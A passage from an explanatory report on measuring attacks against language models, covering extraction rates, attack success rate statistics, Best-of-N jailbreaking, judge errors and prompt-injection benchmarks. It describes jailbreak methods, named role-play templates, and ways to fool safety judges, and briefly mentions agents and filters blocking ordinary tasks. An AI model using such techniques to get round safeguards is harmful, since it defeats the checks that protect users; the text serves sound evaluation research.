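A random code either appears in a reply or doesn't, but a book or a system prompt can leak in part. Ahmed and colleagues dealt with this by counting only long matches. They found the passages shared by the book and the model's output, joined those separated by a few differing words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The recovery rate is then

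words in the remaining passages / words in the book.

This strict rule misses some copied text and excludes imitation. For example, GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters in the right scene but scored exactly zero. Even a low percentage can be a lot of copied text, since the 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

A looser rule for counting matches can make a model appear to have memorised far more. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three models, then gave them plot summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. Its highest coverage figures were between 85% and 90% of a book. Cooper (2026), who also worked on the January extraction study, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure counts any five consecutive matching words. Researchers usually require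 about 37, because many shorter phrases occur by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording. The models wrote 100 versions of every passage, which gave short matches many chances to occur.

Cooper also cites one of the paper's own comparisons, in which GPT-4o fine-tuned on invented stories instead of real books still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest matching passage was 18 words. Cooper accepts that some of the longer passages in the study, up to about 460 words, are real extraction, but objects to the headline percentages because they combine such passages with matches that are not evidence of extraction. Without a test on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how large each share is.

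The same problem arises on a smaller scale with system prompts, where a leak's score may not reflect its seriousness. Sahu and colleagues' judge gave a paraphrase of one rule the same verdict as a complete copy of the prompt, including the key. In Deep and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all three secrets but scored only 0.90 because the reply left out the assistant's name, which someone seeking the passwords would not need.

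A PIN can leak in part. An attacker who learns two digits of a four-digit PIN and their positions has 100 possibilities left instead of 10,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues guessed the right PIN first in 24 of 50 cases and had it among their top five guesses in 36. If the protected system allows five attempts, 36 of 50 is the better measure of the risk.

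## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of attempts the attacker gets and on other choices that published figures often leave out.

### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR with the result of a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, that figure describes the people in the trial. Doctors care about it because it estimates the chance of survival for similar patients elsewhere. In the same way, an ASR of 65% describes one set of attacks, and people use it to estimate α, the probability that such an attack succeeds on such requests. Four choices determine what α is:

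- the goals, meaning the whole range of requests that the test requests should represent
- the attacker's conditions, meaning what the attacker knows, can access and can spend
- the success criterion, which defines a harmful response and which the judge then tries to apply
- the counting rule, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities being estimated must be worth comparing. For example, comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must accurately measure its own probability. This requires test requests that represent the goals and a judge that applies the criterion correctly.

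The requests themselves can fail this condition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests they wrote that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven arguably would, and answering the other two clearly would not. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR without doing much wrong.

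Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. Nobody has matched the crime and hate speech requests for difficulty, so a higher ASR for crime may only mean that the crime requests were easier to get answered.

### One request, many attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

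This formula applies to a single request. An ASR is an average over many, so putting it into the formula can give a very wrong answer. Suppose two maths tutors may give hints but not solutions. Tutor A has a 1% chance of giving away the solution every time a pupil asks, whatever the problem. Tutor B always gives away the solution to one problem in a hundred and never to the others. A test with one attempt per problem would give both an expected ASR of 1%.

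| Attempts at each problem | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

A pupil who keeps asking gets nearly every solution from Tutor A. From Tutor B, the pupil gets the solutions to the leaky problems on the first try and gains nothing by asking again. Real models fall between the two. Because 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ rises more and more slowly as p increases, differences in p between requests can only lower the any-of-K ASR for a given average p. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and finding the true figure requires sending each request many times.

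In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this spread by having GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application and sending each one 50 times. Many attacks almost never worked, while some worked fairly often. If each had been tried only once, some weak attacks would have counted as successes and some strong ones as failures.

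There are more ways to calculate a success rate when an attacker has several templates. Suppose a pupil has three templates for getting solutions out of a tutor and tries each once on ten problems. The first works on problems 1 to 4, the second on problems 3 to 6, and the third on problems 7 and 8. On average, a template works 33% of the time. The best template works on 40% of the problems, and at least one template works on 80%. Papers call all three figures an attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label "Top-1" can mean either of the last two. The 40% is also slightly inflated, because the pupil picked the best template using the same problems that produced its score. Testing that template on new problems would give a fairer figure.

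### 392 tries against one

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a real comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient attack GCG.

Generation Exploitation took eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG built a suffix over 500 steps but took only one reply from the finished version. Generation Exploitation's figure is close to an any-of-392 ASR and GCG's is a one-shot ASR, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces along the way, which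 would give both attacks the same number of chances.

They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (the settings with the most randomness), while the any-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests but left fewer requests with practically no chance of success, so the model became more like Tutor A while the average barely changed.

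Repetition alone is a strong attack. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%.

The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of real harm. The temperature was 2.0, far above ordinary settings, and some of the requests were harmless. The judge, a classifier developed for Generation Exploitation, may also have counted too many replies as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a classifier from the same work to their own repetition test on Llama 2 7B, it counted 80% of the requests as successes, compared with 50% under their written rubric and 100% under a check for stock refusal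 phrases. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%.

Even 42% is high for an attack that only repeats the request. A jailbreak that gets K attempts should therefore be compared with K attempts at the plain request, and only the difference is evidence that the jailbreak has any effect.

The budget can also change which of two jailbreaks looks better. On Vicuna 7B, another 2023 model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a science-fiction template scored 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies, the template rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. This limit also cut the rewording attack from five searches to one, which left it with a single starting point, so the number of replies doesn't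 explain the whole reversal.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that randomly alters a request's letters and capitals until the model gives a harmful reply. Each of the N attempts starts from the original request, without using the results of earlier attempts, and the changes are small enough that a person could still read it. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests and see the model's replies.

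Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 harmful requests and on models that companies have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 plain requests (0.6%). The attack's ASR on that model was 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o it was 50% with 100 attempts, which cost about $9, and 89% with 10,000. A later version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the attack also succeeded against reasoning models such as o1.

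Both the random changes and the repetition contribute to Best-of-N's success. With 500 attempts per request, it succeeded on 68% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times the rate from sending the plain request 500 times), 56% against GPT-4o (22 times) and 24% against Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.5 times). But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the new replies were harmful. Each altered prompt had given the model another chance to fail, and the attacker had kept the one that happened to work.

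The growth in the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shows that the attack succeeded quickly on some requests but failed thousands of times on others. If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply 1 − 0.59¹⁰, or over 99%, after 1,000, but the actual rate was only 78% after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

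where a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they tended to predict too little for the most vulnerable models. A forecast like this is useful to a developer who can't afford the full attack.

Researchers disagree about how far such a curve can be trusted. The power law always approaches 100% as N grows, so it assumes that every request eventually succeeds. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found some requests that succeeded on nearly every draw and many that failed on all 100. It therefore used a model in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed, which caps the ASR below 100%. However, 100 draws are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 draws.

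*Escaping Alignment* (2026) denies that the growth follows a clean power law. It also finds that success grows at different rates with the number of altered prompts and with the number of replies to each prompt. A thousand prompts with one reply each are therefore a different attack from ten prompts with a hundred replies each, and a paper that reports only "1,000 attempts" omits a detail that affects the result.

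### Failures too rare to see in a small test

Sending a request once reveals very little about a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies. But a product that answers a million such requests a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such failures are by sending each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 10,000 times to each of five small open models. The table compares the results with those from a single reply at the least random setting.

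| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column and very different in the second. An automated judge labelled all the replies. With 10,000 chances per request, even a rare mistake by the judge could inflate the figures in the second column.

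Ten thousand replies per request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that refuses less, by weakening the internal direction associated with refusal. They collect replies from the copy and then correct for the fact that the copy is more willing to do harm. If x₁ to x_k are the copy's replies, the estimate is

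(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the original model would give the reply, q is the probability that the copy would give it, and h is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the copy gives one particular harmful reply half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002 of a success. In 500 replies from the copy it appears about 250 times, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original's rate. In 500 replies from the original, it would most likely not have appeared.

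The method works badly if the copy is too different from the original, because the original would hardly ever give most of the copy's harmful replies. The researchers therefore searched for a mild alteration, for example by letting the copy write only the first few words before the original takes over. Their estimates agreed with brute-force sampling, using between a tenth and a twentieth as many replies. But the method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. The tests also covered only single messages to models that do not reason before answering.

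Estimates that take little compute made it possible to measure how rewording affects rare failures. Grok 3 wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and some changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The researchers then took 100 of the requests, chose the rewording with the highest estimate for each, and collected 100 replies to that rewording and 100 to the original. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

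| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

In the five-form study, each model got five wordings that the researchers had not picked for their effect. The second column here shows the worst case out of 25, so a user who rewords a request once should expect a much smaller change. Some rewordings also made a request sound more innocent. One left out the original's statement that the user wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. Still, a model can seem safe in 100 replies to one wording and fail easily on another that a user might well have chosen.

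The estimates can also help predict the worst request a product will receive. If a share F of requests have a failure probability below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. That was a fairly easy test, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

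### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the ASR that researchers should expect to measure is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other because the judge makes different errors on each. These figures imply that it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, although only the judge's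 errors differ.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones because of the unusual way the model gave them. In the same work, a rule-based judge scored the attack at 24% on Claude 3 Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT judge reversed the order, with scores of 64% and 36%.

Judges' errors can be large even in a carefully built benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its combined judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At these rates, a model that really fails 10% of the time would have an expected ASR of 0.836 × 0.1 + 0.379 × 0.9, or about 42%. A real difference of ten percentage points between two models would appear as less than five. The paper warns against reading its rates as precise. The benchmark grades each system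 against a fixed reference system scored by the same judges, which removes the error common to all systems but not the error that varies between them.

Rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate,

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

but the correction is only as good as the error rates. If the benchmark's judges wrongly flagged 35% of safe responses instead of 37.9%, the same measured ASR of 42% would point to a true rate of about 15% instead of 10%.

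False positives matter more when an attack gets many attempts at each request, because a single false positive makes the request count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures, with independent mistakes, would count 39.5% of requests as successfully attacked after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt had failed. The distortion is greatest for attacks that rely on huge numbers of weak attempts. Suppose one in 1,000 altered prompts succeeds, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will flag about 9 successes and 100 failures, so about 8% of the flagged replies are real successes.

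*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this pattern. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful). They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues had largely avoided the problem by reading every flagged reply themselves, though they counted a reply as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete.

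Judges can also easily be misled into marking harmful responses as safe. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) added harmless text around the harmful part of responses that people had labelled, leaving that part unchanged. This reversed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start was enough in 39% to 88% of cases. A classifier trained for the task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, but an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts. A model that apologises and then complies could therefore look safer than it is if a chat model does the judging.

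### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a language model acts as the judge, the wording of its instructions affects its verdicts, just as the wording of a request affects refusals. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they differed in whether the judge checked a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

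| Model that gave the responses | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Most of the disagreement came from changes in wording, with the structure of the task and the judge's role held fixed. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every set of instructions, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped ranks depending on the wording. The ranking of models with similar scores may therefore depend on the wording of instructions that few readers see.

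The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the harmful rate changed by 39.6 percentage points. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points. People also disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, so the judge may have been filling a gap in the definition. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably have given much more stable results. Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so the experiment shows that the instructions produce different verdicts but not which instructions are right.

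### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials. If its true success probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

For larger numbers of trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. FAR.AI used this calculation with 1,000 trials to get its minimum cost for finding a jailbreak. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives a slightly higher bound of 3.6% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. It also warns that bootstrapping, a common way to compute an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, is misleading when those results contain no successes. The resamples then contain none either, so the interval runs from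 zero to zero, which looks like perfect certainty.

An upper bound of 3% can still leave a lot of risk. If p were 3%, someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, the bound rises to about 4%.

The trials determine what the bound applies to. Trying a hundred different requests once each limits the one-shot ASR for requests of that kind, whereas trying one request a hundred times limits the ASR for that request only, and with Tutor B would reveal nothing about the other problems. Related requests provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a benchmark contains ten versions of each of ten requests, and the versions of a request always succeed or fail together, it amounts to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. Statistical tests often ignore this, and *Breaking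 the Assumptions* acknowledges that its tests treat prompts as independent.

An attacker who learns breaks the assumption completely, because each attempt depends on earlier ones and p changes during the attack. For example, the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel made no progress until midway through its training. The early failures could have supported a low bound on p, but only for the kind of input the attacker later abandoned.

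Only whole attacks can be independent trials, each starting from scratch and running to the end of its budget. If a hundred runs all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that a new run of the same attack has at most about a 3% chance of success. After one failed run, that upper limit is 95%. Neither limit applies to a different attacker with a better method. The 5,000 messages that Deep and colleagues sent against their combined prompt-based defences came from a single run of a learning attacker, so they count as one trial.

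### What a reported rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both recommend what researchers should publish with an ASR. Together with the arithmetic above, their advice leads to this list:

- the requests, how the researchers chose them, and whether they developed the attack on the same ones
- the exact model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and any other defences in place
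- what the attacker knew, could access and received as feedback, and whether the attack was developed on this system or transferred from another
- the largest number of prompts per request, the number of replies per prompt, the rule for stopping, and the cost of any other models or computation the attack used
- the counting rule, with the one-shot ASR next to any any-of-K ASR
- the result of sending the unaltered requests the same number of times under the same settings
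- the definition of success, the judge's model and full instructions, and whether the same judge also guided the attack
- the judge's true and false positive rates against human labels, separately for each model and attack
- the number of independent trials or complete runs, with an interval for the rate, including an upper bound when nothing succeeded.

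## How to build a benchmark that allows for tuning and rewording

A benchmark settles many of these details in advance, so that different people can test different systems in the same way. It supplies attack goals, a judge or program that decides whether an attack has achieved them, and often some ready-made attacks. The attacks usually go out of date sooner than the goals.

### What the best-known benchmarks supply

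HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are collections of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. HarmBench's standard set has 200 requests and JailbreakBench has 100. Researchers still use both. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a September 2026 study of defences, Luo and Han ran their attacks on JailbreakBench's requests with HarmBench's judge, then checked their main results on HarmBench's requests. *MJ* (2026) took goals from both to test a new multi-turn attacking model.

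AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests prompt injection. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, has 96 user tasks and 35 attack goals in the four original settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel-booking app and a bank. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated setting, such as whether a file has disappeared. This avoids using a judge model, which the same attack might fool. The program reports how many user tasks the agent completed with and without an attack, and how many attack goals it carried out.

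The Inspect Evals version and *Render Before Reading* (2026), another September study of a defence, both use release 1.2.1 of the tasks. But two teams using AgentDojo may get different results. With the same default attack, GPT-4o's ASR was 47.7% on the original leaderboard in 2024 and 31.4% in the Inspect Evals version in 2025. Corrections to the tasks and differences in the software that runs the agent could both explain the gap.

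Correcting a benchmark's faults can change its results a lot. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo check that failed an agent for sending a second message, even if the first had completed the task. Fixing AgentDojo's faults raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, ASB, forced the attacker's tool into the test. When the tool was no longer forced in, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

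### How attack lists age

Developers read the same papers and forums as attackers and train models to refuse the attacks they find there. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to several models, both on their own and inside three old templates that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts.

| Template | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
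|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Developer Mode | 99% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| DAN | 95% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| AIM | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On the two newer models, the templates did worse than the plain request, probably because safety training had taught the models to recognise them. GPT-4o would get a perfect score on a benchmark of these templates, but a different template, which disguises the request, succeeded on 98% of requests against it within 36 attempts. With the plain request, 36 attempts succeeded on only 8%.

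The same thing has happened with much newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus and 0.04% on Fable. An attack that used the model's replies to search for a wording that worked succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus and 5.0% for Fable. The search had several tries at each request and each disguise had only one, but this can't explain the gap. Even if no two disguises had succeeded on the same request, together they would have worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus and 0.2% for Fable.

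Attacks don't age at the same rate everywhere, since FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor.

An old attack list can hide a weakness even when a benchmark's tasks are still good. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks in AgentDojo well. CAISI staff and British government testers developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, where nobody had tuned them.

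Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suspect that training a model on just the format of a benchmark can improve its score, even if the model never sees the questions. They compare this with intrusion detection, where researchers used datasets from the 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets had become obsolete within two years.

### What a fixed set does well

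Testing with a fixed attack set takes little work, because researchers find the attacks once and afterwards only have to send them. Anyone can repeat the test, and every model gets the same inputs. A tuned attack instead produces different inputs for each model, and a small change in its settings can change the result.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep these advantages while replacing outdated attacks. The researchers ran published attacks on four small open models, collected the prompts, and kept those that worked on the most models. The set had an average ASR of 81.8% on models not used to build it, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. Developers can update the set by rerunning these steps with newer models and attacks.

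The strongest attacks do not make the best benchmark for ranking models, because they break nearly every model. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as separated if the 95% intervals around their attack success rates (ASRs) did not overlap. A set of prompts chosen purely for success separated 71.1% of model pairs. A set built by choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn separated 84.4%, with a lower ASR of 73.3%.

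A refreshed set still contains no attack tuned to the defence under test, so a good score on it has the same limits as one on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Letting the attack vary over several rounds

The benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 has 21 scenarios. Each fixes the model's task, the place where the attacker can write and the program that checks for success, so only the text of the attack varies. In one scenario, a model decides which papers a conference should accept. The attacker can write only the author's reply to the reviewers, and succeeds if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low.

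A second language model writes the attack. It has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it receives the defending model's reply and the result of the check. The defending model starts every round with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each defending model.

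| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All the rows come from the same battles, scored at different cut-offs. A one-round test would have found almost nothing, and the rates were still rising at round 15. The contrast between early and late rounds is partly due to the scenario design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to allow attacks that succeed only after several rounds.

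They also tested whether the extra rounds helped only by giving the attacker more tries. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker that had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the gain came from learning from earlier attempts.

The results also depended on which model attacked. Against the same three defending models, Claude won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. A benchmark that used only GPT-5.4 to attack would have made all three models look safer. The way success was checked affected the results too. The main check ignored some places where a secret could appear, such as inside a refusal. Counting those places raised the number of successful attacks against Claude from 25 to 48 and against GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, which reversed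 their order. Some of the extra cases were harmless, because the model was only repeating something the attacker had written.

Finally, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked against, but in only 12% on the other two models. Saved attacks are therefore useful for retesting the same product, but they are a poor substitute for new attacks when testing a different one. A tester who replays each attack only once should expect about a third to fail even if the product hasn't changed.

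### Charging a defence for harm to its users

An agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 at first, partly because the agent kept putting off payments until it had more details. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter that held a fixed attack's success rate to 8.2% on one agent and 6.4% on another. But with the filter, each agent completed only 1.7% of its ordinary tasks, down from 46.7% and 36.7%.

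*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) proposes a score that accounts for this harm. The data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. In an experiment in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models, since replaced, and varied the order of some of the defences. Players had to enter the password to reach the next level, so the game recorded success without a judge.

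The score for a defence is

V = (1 − λ) × S + λ × U,

where S is the share of attackers who fail, U is the share of legitimate users who finish without the defence blocking them, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to users. Suppose one defence stops 95% of attackers but lets only 70% of users finish, while another stops 85% and lets 95% finish. With λ = 0.5 the second scores higher, 0.90 against 0.825. With λ = 0.1, which might suit a bank, the first wins by 0.925 to 0.86. The formula can't choose λ, but it makes the developer state the choice.

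U depends heavily on which users the developer has in mind. Pfister and colleagues tested defences on 1,000 ordinary requests and on 60 legitimate ones that they had written to resemble attacks, and most defences did much worse on the second group. U also doesn't measure damage to answers that aren't blocked. For example, instructions to protect the password made the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions shorter.

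S also has a weakness, because a player who gets bored and leaves counts as a failed attacker. All the attacks had the same aim, so the results may not carry over to other products.

Recording whole sessions made it possible to test defences that respond to an attacker's behaviour over time. Pfister and colleagues estimated that locking people out after three suspicious prompts would stop 75% of the attacks that had got past all the other checks. A benchmark that sends each attack separately can't measure how many attacks such a rule would stop, or how often it would lock out an innocent user.

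### Choosing which attacks and defences to test

Few testers can afford to run every attack against every combination of defences. Luo and Han began with 19 attacks and 15 defences and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They grouped similar attacks, gave every attack in a group the same number of queries, and kept the most effective ones. They dropped the old character templates, which left five attacks.
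2. They grouped the defences by whether they screen the input, rewrite it or screen the output. Within each group, they kept the defences and combinations that did least harm to ordinary answers.
3. They tested these against the five attacks.
4. They combined the best from different groups and tested again.

The strongest combination used two input filters, a step that rewrites the request, and three output filters. On two old models, it cut the attacks' success rates by 97.4% on average. On the newer GPT-5.4 mini, it stopped every attack but also blocked 7.6% of harmless requests that look risky, none of which the model refused on its own. A lighter pair of input filters stopped 90.4% of the attacks and blocked 1.2% of those requests.

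These figures show how well the defences work against attacks chosen without regard to them. Luo and Han picked the five attacks on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their reason was that choosing attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking. They also chose the attacks by their average over six models, which can hide differences between models. In one group they kept an attack called ReNeLLM, although another, TAP, did better on Claude Sonnet 4, by 17% to 12%. The four steps are a sensible way to draw up a shortlist of defences, but someone still has to tune an attack to each defence on it.

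### A design for one defence

Suppose a company adds a guard model to its maths tutor. The guard reads each reply and blocks any that gives a solution away. The company wants to know how well the guard works and whether each new version is better.

The test uses 100 maths problems as goals. The team develops its attacks on 60 and keeps 40 for the final test, as CAISI did with its office tasks, so that an attack can't score well just because it suits the problems it was built on. A program looks for the right answer in each reply. The equation 3x + 5 = 20 would be a bad choice, because its answer, 5, appears in the question, and a reply that repeated the question would count as a leak. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, since the program would miss an answer given as "one less than six".

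Each problem needs several wordings, for the reasons given in the five-form study. The team writes five, including one in another language, before seeing any results, and checks that each still asks for the solution. It also writes five matching requests that the tutor should answer, such as why we can subtract the same number from both sides of an equation. If the guard blocks these too, it is reacting to equations in general rather than to requests for solutions. A sample of real pupils' questions would show how often the guard wrongly blocks ordinary users.

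The benchmark uses three kinds of attack. The first is a fixed set of 20 published templates, which the company runs on every new version. The second is a tuned attacker, a language model that has a description of the guard, sees each reply, and can send up to 200 messages for each of the 40 reserved problems. The team runs it three times from scratch and reports its success after 10, 50 and 200 messages, much as *AutoPI* (2026) reports success at different budgets. The third is a set of ten held-out templates, which an outside team wrote and the guard's developers have never seen.

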